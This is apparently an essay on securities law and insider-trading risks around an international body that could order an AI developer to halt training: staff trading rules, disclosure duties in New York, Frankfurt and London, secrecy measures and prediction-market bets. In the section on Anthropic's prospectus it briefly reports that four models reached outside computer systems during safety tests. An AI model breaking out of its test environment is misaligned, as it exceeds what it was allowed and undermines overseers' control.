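The older international bodies mostly forbid staff to misuse secrets but let them own whatever investments they like. The IAEA's *The Provisional Staff Regulations of the Agency* (1975) forbid staff to use unpublished information "to private advantage", even after they leave. Under the regulations, immunity doesn't excuse anyone from obeying the law, and a staff member whose immunity comes into question must report it to the director general. The duties they list don't include a ban on owning particular shares. Austria couldn't easily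 add one for foreign shares, because its agreement with the IAEA guarantees officials the freedom to hold foreign securities. A body in Vienna that issued findings on AI capability would have to write such a ban into its own staff rules.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), whose staff see governments' financial plans, also bans short-term speculation in gold and currencies and requires senior staff to disclose their finances. These rules fit the secrets IMF staff usually handle, but for an IMF economist who learned of a halt, the relevant rule would be the general ban on using inside information.

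The ECB has the strictest rules of the three. Its staff rules exempt some private trades, forbid others, and require staff to get permission for a third group and report a fourth afterwards. Staff can avoid some restrictions by giving an outside manager full control of their investments. The ECB's *Ethics* says top officials may hold only certain types of asset and must keep each one for at least a year. If the finding body had the same one-year rule, the Vienna analyst could not have closed her bet on C the day after the halt.

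This kind of rule is also easier to enforce than a ban on misusing secrets. Álvaro Santos Pereira, the governor of Portugal's central bank, bought shares in the retailer Jerónimo Martins and, on 17 December 2025, in the energy company Galp. The ECB's compliance staff made him reverse the purchases, according to The Portugal Post's *Portugal's Central Bank Governor Forced to Unwind Stock Purchases Over Conflict Rules* (2026). They didn't need to prove that he had known anything about either company. In July he told parliament that he had been careless and had given his €3,361 gain to a children's charity, according to Alves's *Governador do BdP assume "imprevidência" na compra de ações e doa mais-valias* (2026).

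Philipp Hildebrand resigned as head of the Swiss National Bank in January 2012 over a currency trade by his wife. She had bought about $500,000 three weeks before the bank capped the value of the franc, which made dollars worth more. He said he hadn't known about the purchase but couldn't prove it. A rule that covered only officials' own accounts would miss a case like his.

The UK's AI Security Institute faced this problem when it appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its first chair in June 2023, because he owned shares in several AI companies relevant to its work. He sold his holdings in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, which was outside the institute's remit, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*. The sale price was fixed at the shares' June 2023 value, so he gained nothing from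 events after his appointment. This must have cost him a lot of money, because Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion in 2023 to more than $60 billion by March 2025. He also arranged to make no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI.

Hogarth remained a partner at Plural, an investment firm, but agreed to stay out of its decisions about companies directly within the institute's remit. He also promised not to share non-public information with outside interests. A finding body would need a longer list of companies that includes chipmakers and cloud providers. It would also need another way to set the sale price, because listed shares sell on an exchange at the current price. An official could instead give away any gain made after being appointed, as Santos Pereira did.

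### What an agreement could add

The simplest clause would ban staff, council members, evaluators and their households from holding or trading shares in developers, chipmakers and cloud providers. They could still own broad index funds. But a ban could drive away many of the best evaluators, because they come from AI companies and have much of their wealth in company shares, some of which they can't yet sell. The treaty could let new recruits put such shares under an outside manager and forfeit later gains, though few would welcome those terms either. The list of companies should also be permanent. If the body added D only when an inquiry began, staff could infer that D was under investigation.

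A duty to disclose holdings would interfere less with recruitment, but Liang evaded such a duty by lying on his forms. Disclosure would work better if staff had to have their brokers send records directly to an ethics officer, as some private firms require. Even then, a secret account in Singapore would go unnoticed until a regulator found it.

The treaty could also waive immunity automatically for insider dealing. However, D's home government could then invent a charge against the evaluator who had tested D's model, to intimidate her or discredit the finding. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised this risk in the Latvian case and warned that abusive prosecutions would break EU law, but a worldwide body would have no equivalent court. To reduce the risk, the waiver could apply only after an independent panel had confirmed, within a fixed time, that a suspicious trade took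 place. The waiver could exclude leaks, since officials have to talk to governments. The treaty should also require the body to hand over access logs and let its staff testify, because a waiver does little good if prosecutors can't get the evidence.

For states, the obvious clause would bar officials who receive a finding from sharing it with the people who manage state investments. Some governments would struggle to keep the two groups separate. Saudi Arabia's crown prince, for example, is both prime minister and chairman of the country's sovereign wealth fund. Other members also could not check compliance unless states opened their funds' records to inspection.

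A freeze on state trading in the affected shares would be easier to verify than an information wall, but if it began when governments received the finding, every fund manager and broker who saw the order would guess that a halt was near. States could avoid that signal by trading these shares only on dates fixed a year ahead. Skipping a date between notification and publication would send the same signal, so they would have to place their orders long before each date and let them go through regardless of what they learned in the meantime. Few finance ministries would accept that for holdings worth billions, and a state outside the agreement could trade whenever it liked.

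## Must the developer tell its investors first?

Governments and officials can usually keep a halt finding to themselves without breaking securities law. D may not be able to, because its investors have a claim to the news too. Suppose D's model passes the repeat test eight weeks before the council votes, and the finding body wants silence until then. D's shares still trade at 96, but company insiders know that a 40% chance of an indefinite halt makes each share worth 84. Anyone who buys during those eight weeks overpays by 12. Whether D has to warn them depends mainly on where its shares are listed and what it has already told investors.

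### Silence is usually lawful in the United States

American law imposes no general duty to publish inside information. In Basic v. Levinson, the Supreme Court said that silence isn't misleading unless a company has a duty to speak. In a 2024 case against Macquarie Infrastructure, it ruled that investors can't sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a pure omission, though they can sue over a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out.

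A company with inside information about itself must therefore disclose it or abstain from trading. D can stay silent for the eight weeks if it doesn't buy or sell its own shares. If a journalist asks about a halt, D can answer "no comment", which the Court treated as equivalent to silence. But D has to give that answer every time, because if it denies an inquiry whenever there isn't one, people will infer from "no comment" that there is one.

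Companies do have to announce some events publicly by filing Form 8-K with the SEC, usually within four business days. The form lists events such as a bankruptcy, a new chief executive or a serious cyberattack, but it has no item for an order to stop training a model. A halt could still require a filing indirectly. If D cancels a large contract with P because it no longer needs the machines, D has to report the cancellation, and investors will ask why D cancelled.

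Nasdaq's rule is broader. Companies listed there, including Anthropic, must promptly disclose material information, though they can generally wait as long as they can keep it confidential. Nasdaq can suspend trading in a company's shares until the company provides an explanation.

D would find it harder to avoid disclosure in its next quarterly report, which must discuss known uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the business. A 40% chance of an indefinite halt could well be such an uncertainty. Reports are due every 13 weeks, so there is about a 60% chance that one falls due during an eight-week wait. The SEC has proposed letting companies report every six months instead, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). That would cut the chance to about 30%.

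### Giving results to evaluators

Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the SEC adopted in 2000, restricts selective disclosure, which means telling some outsiders before the rest of the market. It applies when a company gives inside information to brokers, investment advisers, funds, or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. If D's finance chief deliberately tells one of them about the test, D must tell the public at the same time. If she does so by accident, D must tell the public within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading in New York, whichever is later.

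Independent evaluators such as METR aren't among these recipients, so D can give them the score without publishing it. An evaluator who owns D's shares, or whose employer also advises investors, might be one of these recipients. D can remove the doubt with a confidentiality agreement, because the regulation exempts anyone who expressly agrees to keep the information secret.

Cloud providers that have invested in a developer need the same treatment. Amazon, for example, rents computers to Anthropic and has invested in it. A supplier can normally hear about a customer's plans, but a shareholder who might trade has to promise confidentiality first.

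Regulation FD could also disrupt the finding body's timetable. If D's chief executive hints at a halt while talking to a fund manager who has not agreed to keep it confidential, D has to publish within about a day, even if the council has chosen a later release date.

### When a warning becomes a half-truth

Companies list their risks in annual reports and prospectuses. A warning that something "could" happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 for describing the misuse of users' data as a hypothetical risk when it knew a developer had already misused the data. In 2024 the technology company Unisys paid $4 million for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew hackers had broken into its systems.

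Suppose D's annual report warns that a regulator "could" require it to stop training. That warning is accurate before the first test but misleading once the council has voted for a halt. In between, nobody has ordered D to stop, but few readers would guess from "could" that the chance is 40%. Courts generally judge a statement by what the company knew when it made it, so last year's warning doesn't become fraudulent when the model passes the repeat test. D runs a legal risk if it then repeats the warning in a new report.

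Drug companies have a similar problem, because the FDA often raises concerns long before it decides on a drug. Sanofi expressed optimism about a multiple sclerosis drug without mentioning that the FDA had criticised the design of its trials. A federal appeals court in New York rejected the investors' lawsuit in 2016, partly because experienced investors expect companies and the FDA to argue during a review. The same year, an appeals court in California let a lawsuit against Arena Pharmaceuticals go ahead. Arena had cited animal studies as a reason to expect approval of its weight-loss drug, but hadn't said that the FDA was worried about cancer in rats. By the same reasoning, D could say it hopes to release its model on time, if that's true. It shouldn't support that hope with favourable test results while leaving out the test that could stop the run.

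### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. About 90 of its roughly 300 pages cover risks, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). In one passage, Anthropic admits that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", so it does not present a past failure as only a possibility.

Anthropic also disclosed that it had delayed the first phase of training a new frontier model by more than a month to protect the model's weights (the internal numbers that training produces) from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not name the model, date the delay or say whether the delay had changed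 the launch schedule. The article also reports that four models reached outside computer systems during safety tests, after which Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations and temporarily stopped the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning. D could use similarly general wording about a past halt, but such wording would work less well for a pending one, because investors would want to know which model might be halted and when the council would vote.

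The prospectus also covers future pauses. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, explains that Anthropic assesses each model before release and may delay it, restrict access or withhold it from general use. Under a separate company policy, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" have the final say on whether the risk assessments and resulting plans are adequate. In some cases the board and a trust that can elect most of its members must also approve. Anthropic makes all these decisions itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will adopt the other pacing measures only if the whole industry does.

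Anthropic had two recent government actions to report, the Commerce Department's June order and the Pentagon's decision to designate it a supply-chain risk. *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the company warned of possible revenue losses and business disruption from government actions. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also told investors its views on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". An investor who read all this could hardly call a halt order unthinkable. But general warnings would not protect Anthropic if it sold shares while knowingly leaving a specific finding out of the prospectus.

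Anthropic paused again on 30 November, eleven days after its shares began trading. Amodei announced that it would delay training its latest model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and said no specific incident had prompted the decision, according to Ortutay (2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The shares rose on the news, according to Nolan (2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). An insider who sold short, expecting the usual reaction to a delay, would have lost money. Investors could still react very differently to an indefinite halt imposed by an outside body.

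Amodei made the announcement in an essay on a personal website. Under Regulation FD, companies can use such channels if investors know to look there. The SEC set out this approach in 2013, after the chief executive of Netflix posted viewing figures on a personal Facebook page. So well before any finding, D should decide where it would announce a halt and tell investors.

### Publication rules in the EU and Britain

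By contrast, Article 17 of MAR and its British equivalent require an issuer to publish, as soon as possible, inside information that directly concerns it. The duty applies only to companies that have requested or approved trading of their securities on a European or British market. Nvidia's shares trade in Frankfurt, which brings them under the ban on insider dealing but doesn't by itself oblige Nvidia to publish anything. Anthropic sold its shares on Nasdaq, so the duty wouldn't apply to it either unless it sought a European listing.

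Suppose that D has done so, and its shares trade in New York, Frankfurt and London. According to the law firm CMS, D may delay publication in London if publishing at once would harm its legitimate interests, the delay is unlikely to mislead the public, and D can keep the information confidential.

D could probably meet the first condition while the finding was only a draft, because publishing a decision that the council might reverse would hurt D needlessly. The EU markets regulator, ESMA, accepts a similar argument from banks that have received a draft decision from their supervisor. But the finding body's wish for secrecy isn't enough, because the law protects only D's interests here.

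The second condition depends on what D has said before. If D told investors in spring that its next model would be ready by September, staying silent about a likely halt could mislead them. The third condition gets harder to meet as the finding spreads to officials whom D can't control.

The EU relaxed its disclosure rule on 5 June 2026, so an issuer now has to publish only the final event in a drawn-out process (HSF Kramer, *Amendments to EU MAR*). It must keep confidential any intermediate step that counts as inside information (Oxford Law Blogs, 2026). If that information leaks, the issuer must publish it (Arthur Cox, *EU MAR Reforms*, 2026).

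The European Commission has listed 35 final events to help companies apply the new rule. Jones Day's *Inside Information in Protracted Processes* (2026) notes that the list isn't exhaustive, so companies must judge other cases themselves and justify their decisions if a regulator asks. For a halt, the natural final event is when D learns of the council's decision. A regulator might object that the repeat test is a separate, completed event, since it establishes what D's model can do. D would answer that the result matters to investors mainly because it could lead to a halt.

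The EU also now lets a company delay news of a final event only if the news does not contradict what the company has already told the market. Eubelius' *Listing Act* advises issuers to be careful with forward-looking statements for this reason. Because D has promised a model by September, it could not keep a halt secret after the vote, even for a few days.

One finding could therefore produce three different duties:

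| What D knows | New York | Frankfurt | London |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passed the repeat test | May stay silent | May stay silent if it keeps the result confidential | Must publish unless it meets the conditions for delay |
| Staff have written a provisional finding | May stay silent | May stay silent if it keeps the finding confidential | Must publish unless it meets the conditions for delay |
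| The council has voted for a halt | May stay silent for a time, subject to Nasdaq's rule and its next report | Must publish unless it meets the conditions for delay | Must publish unless it meets the conditions for delay |

The New York column applies if D isn't trading and has said nothing misleading. In practice the strictest column sets the timing, because an announcement in London reaches New York within seconds. If D's British lawyers conclude after the repeat test that D can't delay disclosure, the finding body loses its eight weeks of secrecy everywhere.

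### Two existing ways to keep an issuer silent

The US Attorney General can delay one kind of disclosure, a company's report of a cyberattack. The company must normally file it within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. It can wait longer if the Attorney General finds that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC in writing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident*. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and extensions can bring the total to 120. Requesting a delay doesn't pause the four-day deadline, according to the consultancy Protiviti.

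AT&T used this procedure in 2024 after hackers copied call and text records of nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and AT&T announced the theft about twelve weeks after learning of it.

The Attorney General may lose this power to delay reports, because the SEC could repeal the duty to make them. The *Joint Petition for Rulemaking* on the SEC's website asks for that repeal, and LexBlog describes the duty's future as uncertain under the SEC's Republican majority. The duty still applied in April 2026, when SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) asked for changes to it.

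A version for halts would have the same weakness today, because Form 8-K doesn't require companies to report a halt. The SEC could create such a duty, perhaps with four business days to report a final finding, and let the Attorney General postpone the report while governments secured the model's weights. However, a US delay wouldn't bind regulators in London or Frankfurt, and it would let one government decide when the world learned of a finding against its own leading company. The existing power might already help if the halt were triggered by an event such as a model breaking into D's own systems, because D might have to report that event as a cyber incident.

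Banks face stricter secrecy rules. American regulators treat their examination reports and ratings as confidential supervisory information, which belongs to the regulator, and a bank may not publish it without permission. The bank must still tell investors about its actual condition. For example, it must disclose large losses on its loans, but it may not reveal that examiners gave it a poor rating because of them.

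For a halt, the agreement could make draft findings the property of the finding body and require member states to punish a developer that published one. Member states would also have to change their securities laws, because an international body can't exempt D from MAR by itself. Separating the finding from the facts behind it would be harder. A bank can disclose its losses without revealing its rating, but if D tells investors that its model scored 83% on a test with a limit of 80%, it has almost told them the finding. A ban that also covered the score would force D to hide a fact about its own product.

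Investors can lose a lot of money from this kind of secrecy. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, the Federal Reserve revealed that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed. A halt agreement could limit the harm by setting a date after which D could publish even if the council had not voted.

MAR lets a bank delay disclosure when publication could threaten the financial system, if the regulator consents, the delay is in the public interest, and the information stays confidential. A similar exception for AI developers would solve the problem in London, because delay would depend on the public's interests instead of D's. But the regulator would have to learn of the draft finding before it could consent, so more people would know about it.

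### What D has to freeze

While D stays silent, it must stop most dealings in its own securities. Share offerings are the riskiest. If D sells 10 million new shares at 96 knowing they are worth 84, the buyers overpay by 120 million. Under the Securities Act of 1933, they can sue over a materially misleading prospectus without proving that D meant to deceive them. D must therefore disclose the test or postpone the sale, and the same applies to bonds whose value depends on the halt.

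A private developer also has the option of telling prospective investors in confidence. OpenAI could do this in its current fundraising, but its agreements with the funds would also need to cover shares in chipmakers and cloud providers.

Executives also have to stop selling shares, except under plans they made beforehand. Under SEC rules, directors and senior officers must wait at least 90 days between adopting such a plan and the first trade, so a plan made in the week before the repeat test could not allow any sales during the eight-week wait. D should also postpone granting share options, because if it grants them at the current price just before a clearance, executives gain at the other shareholders' expense.

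**Buybacks**, in which a company buys its own shares from investors, are most dangerous before good news. Suppose rumours of a halt have pushed D's shares down to 80, and D knows the council will clear it. Each share D buys will soon be worth 100, and the investor who sold it misses out on the extra 20.

The oil refiner Andeavor made this kind of mistake in 2018, when it spent $250 million on its own shares while its chief executive was about to resume merger talks with Marathon Petroleum. Andeavor's lawyers approved the buyback after deciding that the talks weren't material, without asking the chief executive how likely a deal was. Marathon soon agreed to pay far more per share than Andeavor had paid, and in 2020 Andeavor paid a $20 million penalty to settle an SEC case over its internal controls. D's lawyers would need to ask the evaluators the same kind of question before approving any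 trade.

Stopping everything at once can reveal the secret. If D buys shares every day and suddenly stops, its broker will wonder why. D could avoid this by giving the broker fixed instructions before any inquiry starts and letting the purchases continue whatever it learns later. A share offering can't continue regardless of what D learns, because the prospectus has to be accurate when investors buy.

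A long freeze would hurt a developer that needs money. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards should ask their finance chief to model a 90-day delay, including the computing bills that would continue. Anthropic could probably withstand a long freeze, since Mowshowitz puts its funds at $131 billion. A developer that relied on raising new money every few months might have to reveal the finding to survive.

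### What C and P must do if D tells them

D may have to warn C that it might cancel an order, or ask P to keep machines available in case the halt is short. It should do so only under an agreement that forbids both disclosure and trading. C and P then can't safely trade D's shares. If the possible loss is material to either company, that company should also stop its own buybacks, offerings and executives' sales. The loss might not be material to a company as large as Amazon, but it almost certainly would be to a cloud provider that depended on D.

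They don't automatically have to publish the news. In the United States, C can stay silent like D, but its sales forecasts can mislead investors. Suppose C has forecast revenue of 10 billion next quarter, including 2 billion from D, and a halt would cancel all of D's orders. With a 40% chance of a halt, C should expect to lose 800 million, or 8% of its forecast. If it repeats the old forecast on a call with analysts without mentioning any doubt, it may be telling them a half-truth.

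Article 17 of MAR is narrower than the trading ban, because it requires C to publish only information that *directly* concerns it. A draft finding about D's model probably concerns C only indirectly, so C can't trade on it but needn't announce it. If D then cancels a large order, that concerns C directly, and C may have to publish even if D is still silent. The European duty to publish could therefore apply to ASML, a chip-equipment maker listed in Amsterdam and several steps removed from the halt, but not to the American developer that had to stop.

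If P's engineers noticed the idle machines before D said anything, D would have had no chance to ask for a new promise of secrecy, but P's managers still couldn't safely trade P's shares. If P offered D's unused machines to other customers, it would also have to explain why so many had suddenly become available.

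## How can the finding be kept secret, and what if it leaks?

D can delay publication in London only while the finding stays confidential, and most of the people who could leak it don't work for D. Suppose each person who knows has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it on any given day. If $n$ people know for $t$ days and act independently, the chance of at least one leak is:

$$1 - 0.999^{nt}$$

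| People who know | 1 day | 1 week | 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1% | 8% | 49% |
| 300 | 26% | 88% | over 99.9% |

The daily figure is invented, and real leaks aren't independent, because one careless ministry can cause several. But the formula multiplies the number of officials who know by the number of days they know, so halving either protects the finding equally.

### What the FCA advises public bodies

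The FCA recommends that public bodies start by giving inside information a stronger security classification, with its own handling rules. But if staff at a finding body put this label only on drafts that went against a developer, anyone who saw it on D's file would know which way the decision was going. Every test of every model therefore needs the same label from the first score onwards.

The FCA suggests ordinary controls, such as restricted folders, encrypted drives, locked cabinets and limits on personal email and messaging apps. It also suggests checking people's suitability and conflicts of interest before giving them access, and giving access to as few people as possible. An evaluator who reruns D's test doesn't need to know what the first team found. If the finding body also orders some reruns at random, she can infer little even from an urgent request.

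The body should also be able to identify everyone who has access, for instance by keeping an insider list, which is a dated record of everyone given a piece of inside information. MAR requires issuers to record when and why each person got access, but this duty doesn't bind public bodies. Someone asked the FCA to recommend that public bodies record dates and times too, but it chose not to be prescriptive, according to its *Primary Market Bulletin Issue No. 29* (2020). A finding body should record them anyway. If an evaluator's husband sold C's shares at 10:15 and she first opened the file at 10:40, the list helps to clear them both.

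Recipients need a warning that they hold inside information and may not trade on it or pass it on unlawfully. The FCA suggests asking outsiders beforehand whether they are comfortable receiving it. But a minister's aide who got that question by phone would realise that a finding was coming. The finding body could instead get delegates' consent once a year, before any inquiry starts.

Sharing the draft with companies is riskier. MAR allows it only when necessary in the normal course of someone's work or duties. The FCA's example of unacceptable sharing is telling a few interested companies about proposals that will affect them before those proposals are published. D has a good claim to see the draft because it needs to reply. Its rivals don't need to reply, so if they also have to pause, the finding body should notify them only at the moment of publication.

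The FCA recommends keeping the time between sharing and publication as short as possible. The finding body can't shorten D's time to reply much without being unfair, but it can brief governments last.

### Locked rooms

The US Department of Agriculture has tried to keep market-moving numbers secret for more than a century. In 1905 it discovered that one of its statisticians, Edwin Holmes, was leaking the cotton crop report to speculators. According to the department's own histories, he signalled to an accomplice outside by moving a window blind. In 1909 Congress made it a crime for officials to leak crop figures or speculate on them.

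In deciding the case in 1910, the Supreme Court held that a conspiracy to obstruct a government department's work can defraud the United States even if the government loses no money. Prosecutors can bring this conspiracy charge even if the secret isn't property, unlike the wire fraud charge in Blaszczak's case, but it requires at least two conspirators.

After the scandal, the department began preparing its crop reports in a locked room. Today the staff work behind a guarded door, with covered windows and no phones or internet, until the report comes out. Until August 2018, reporters could join them and write their stories in advance. The department ended this because news agencies could get the figures to their paying customers about two seconds before the public could download them, which is long enough for a computer to trade on them.

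Keeping people who have the news in a locked room seems to prevent leaks better than trusting them to keep it secret. Bernile, Hu and Tang (2016), in *Can Information Be Locked Up?*, studied trading between 1997 and 2013 during embargoes, when reporters had US government news but had promised not to release it yet. The economists measured whether traders were buying or selling S&P 500 futures unusually heavily during each embargo, and compared this with the news that was then announced.

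Economists found that during the embargoes before the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions, trading leaned in the direction of the coming surprise and predicted how the market would react. They estimated the total profits at between $14 million and $256 million. They found no such pattern before the embargoes began, which suggests that the information leaked from the embargo and not from inside the Fed. They also found none during the lockups for jobs, producer-price and GDP figures. But they couldn't identify who traded, and real surprises from the Fed are rare.

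Later work found early trading before other announcements. Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2019), in *Price Drift before U.S. Macroeconomic News*, examined 21 kinds of US economic news that move markets. For seven of them, prices began moving in the right direction about 30 minutes before the official release, and on average about half of the total adjustment had happened by the time of the release. The economists suspect a mixture of leaks and skilful forecasting from private data. Both could happen with a halt, but restricting access to the finding can prevent only leaks.

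### Why a halt is harder to hide than a crop report

The crop statisticians combine their most sensitive figures only after the doors are locked, a few hours before release, and no farmer has to act on them before then. The finding against D takes weeks, and D, P and several governments may have to act on it before the public hears about it.

The council could borrow part of the method by voting in a locked room and publishing before anyone leaves. Insiders would have no time to trade on the final result. But delegates couldn't consult their governments about what they had heard in the room, and D's home government would have no time to prepare to enforce the halt. A locked room also wouldn't prevent trading on the provisional finding, which already makes it profitable to sell C short.

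D's own staff are a bigger problem. If D suspends the run after the failed test, hundreds of engineers may notice within hours. One remedy is to pause every run at fixed points for testing, whatever the scores, so that engineers can't infer a failed test from a pause alone. They would start to wonder only when this pause lasted longer than usual.

Outsiders could notice the drop in power use. Suppose D's run uses 100,000 of P's chips, each drawing 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the cooling. Stopping the run could cut P's demand by 140 megawatts, less whatever the idle chips still draw. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reported that power use could swing by tens of megawatts when the chips in a large training run paused or restarted together. As with the burning factory in the FCA's handbook, someone who notices the drop from a public road can usually trade on it.

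D could hide the drop by giving the chips other work, or even pointless calculations. Two weeks of pointless calculations at 140 megawatts would use about 47,000 megawatt-hours, which would cost $2.8 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. A large developer could afford that, but D's lawyers might worry that faking a training run would mislead investors.

### Betting on a halt

An insider could bet on prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi instead of trading shares. Users there buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 10 cents means that bettors put the chance at roughly 10%.

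A contract on whether D will halt its run by the end of March might trade at 10 cents. An analyst who knows that the council has voted for a halt buys 50,000 contracts. Her buying pushes the price to 25 cents, and she pays 16 cents on average, or $8,000. When the finding comes out, she collects $50,000, a profit of $42,000. If she had used the same $8,000 to sell C short at $97 and bought the shares back at $70, she would have made about $2,200. With the contract, she also doesn't have to guess how a halt would affect P. The main drawback for her is that few people may want to take the other side of a very large bet.

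People already seem to bet on secrets from AI companies. In December 2025, a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by the 13th, and it released GPT-5.2 on the 11th. The Information reported that four of these accounts together made more than $13,000. They may have guessed well, since an outsider can often tell that a launch is near. The article also reported that more companies were making sure their trading policies covered prediction markets. In May 2026, according to ABC News' *'Survival is at stake'* (2026), prosecutors charged a Google employee with using inside information to make more than $1 million on Polymarket bets about what people were searching for on Google.

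#### Military secrets

The best-documented case involves Gannon Van Dyke, a US special forces soldier who helped plan and carry out the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. The Justice Department's *U.S. Soldier Charged With Using Classified Information To Profit* alleges that he opened a Polymarket account around 26 December and made about 13 bets, all on events such as Maduro losing power or US forces entering Venezuela by the end of January. He staked $33,034 and made a profit of $409,881, more than twelve times his stake.

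Reports of unusual trading appeared soon after the raid. According to the indictment, Van Dyke then asked Polymarket to delete his account, falsely claiming he had lost access to his email. He had sent most of the money to a foreign cryptocurrency vault and then to a new brokerage account. He pleaded not guilty.

Other bets look suspicious, though no one has identified the bettors. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an Associated Press report that new Polymarket accounts had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from well-timed bets on a US-Iran ceasefire on 7 April. A letter from the Office of Rep. Pappas (2026) mentions one trader who made nearly $1 million by predicting unannounced American and Israeli operations against Iran, with a 93% success rate.

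*Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes a systematic search for such bets by the Anti-Corruption Data Collective, a research group. The group checked all markets settled by 5 May for wagers of at least $2,500 on outcomes with odds of 35% or less. It picked out 566 accounts. Most were new accounts that placed a lucrative long-shot bet, cashed out and disappeared. Among the 566 accounts, 152 had bet on military events, with an average win rate of 97.2% and total winnings of $8 million. The win rate is weaker evidence of inside information if the researchers chose accounts partly because they had won, and it can't show how many of the 152 belonged to insiders rather than lucky gamblers.

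#### Which rules apply

The US Commodity Exchange Act covers futures and swaps, and its main fraud rule works much like Rule 10b-5. Since 2010 the Act has also barred federal employees from using nonpublic government information for personal gain in these markets. Lawyers call this the Eddie Murphy rule, after the 1983 film *Trading Places*, in which two brokers try to profit from a stolen crop report. According to Axios' *U.S. soldier arrested for allegedly betting on Maduro raid* (2026), Van Dyke's case was the first in which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates these markets, brought insider-trading charges over event contracts.

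Much of the case depends on whether a bet on Maduro was a swap. A contract on an event counts as a swap if the event is associated with a potential financial, economic or commercial consequence. Van Dyke's lawyers said the bets were gambling because Maduro's removal had no direct economic effect. The judge, Margaret Garnett, responded by asking about Venezuela's oil wealth (Fisher, 2026, *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet*). She thought the core of the alleged crime was an official's use of classified information and said, "The swap is just part of it." She also noted that Polymarket users must agree not to bet on inside information.

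Prosecutors called the contracts "inherently economic" and said they would be swaps even under the test used by another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit (Tupikova, 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). The trial was due to open in New York on 7 December without a decision on whether the contracts were swaps (Tupikova, 2026, *Van Dyke Polymarket Trial Set to Open Over Maduro Capture Bets*). Less than a week earlier, Van Dyke had also argued that prosecutors hadn't linked the alleged crimes to New York (WDBO, 2026, *Soldier who placed Polymarket bets on Maduro raid*).

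A contract on a halt at D should be easier to classify as a swap, because a halt would directly affect the revenue of several listed companies. But the Eddie Murphy rule bans trading only by American officials, and most of the finding body's staff would not be American officials, so prosecutors would have to show that an evaluator had deceived the body by misusing its secret, as they would if she had traded C's shares.

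MAR may not cover this contract, because it applies to derivatives whose price depends on a security that trades in the EU, and this contract depends on an event. An evaluator in Vienna might therefore be able to bet on the finding without breaking MAR, even though she couldn't trade C or tip anyone off. Britain can treat such a bet as cheating at gambling. In April 2025 its Gambling Commission charged 15 people over bets on the date of the 2024 general election, which the prime minister had kept secret.

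Congress has been slower to change the law. On 30 April the Senate unanimously barred senators and their staff from prediction markets, according to POGO's *Accountability Groups to Congress*. The House began an investigation in May, and its staff concluded in November that existing insider-trading law applies to these markets, according to The Highland County Press' *House Oversight Committee releases memorandum on insider trading risks in prediction markets*. Between those months, *Kalshi’s Clout in Washington Grows as New Regulatory Efforts Languish* (Alfred, 2026) reported that even safeguards the platforms supported had stalled.

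Two House Democrats proposed rewarding people who report insider trading on prediction markets (Bulusu, 2026, *US lawmakers introduce bill to crack down on insider trading*). Another bill, announced in December, would bar the president, members of Congress and Supreme Court justices from betting on these markets (Tupikova, 2026, *Crow, Levin Unveil Bill Barring Officials From Prediction Markets*). That ban wouldn't cover international evaluators, so the body making the finding would need to include one in its own staff rules.

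The platforms could help enforce it. ABC News reports that Kalshi opened more than 200 investigations in 2025 and more than that in the first three months of 2026. It matches customers' names against lists of campaign staff, who may not bet on elections. A finding body could give Kalshi a permanent list of its employees for the same purpose. It shouldn't hand over the insider list for D's case, because Kalshi would then know that there was a case.

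### How a bet gives the secret away

When the analyst bought her contracts, she raised the apparent chance of a halt from 10% to 25%. If investors believe the new price, C's shares should fall from 97 to:

$$0.75 \times 100 + 0.25 \times 70 = 92.5$$

A jump in the price of a contract on a halt at D has only one obvious explanation, whereas an unexplained fall in C's shares could have many. Polymarket trades are also public, though the accounts don't carry names. Landymore reports that one suspicious account bet on American military action in Iran hours before the bombing began, and that two copycats then bet $200,000 and $100,000. Copycats would push the price of the halt contract up further and spread the analyst's secret without knowing who she was.

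Foreign intelligence agencies can watch the same prices, and so can anyone who wants to steal D's model before governments secure its weights. A leaked halt is therefore dangerous even apart from any harm to investors.

### What to do after a leak

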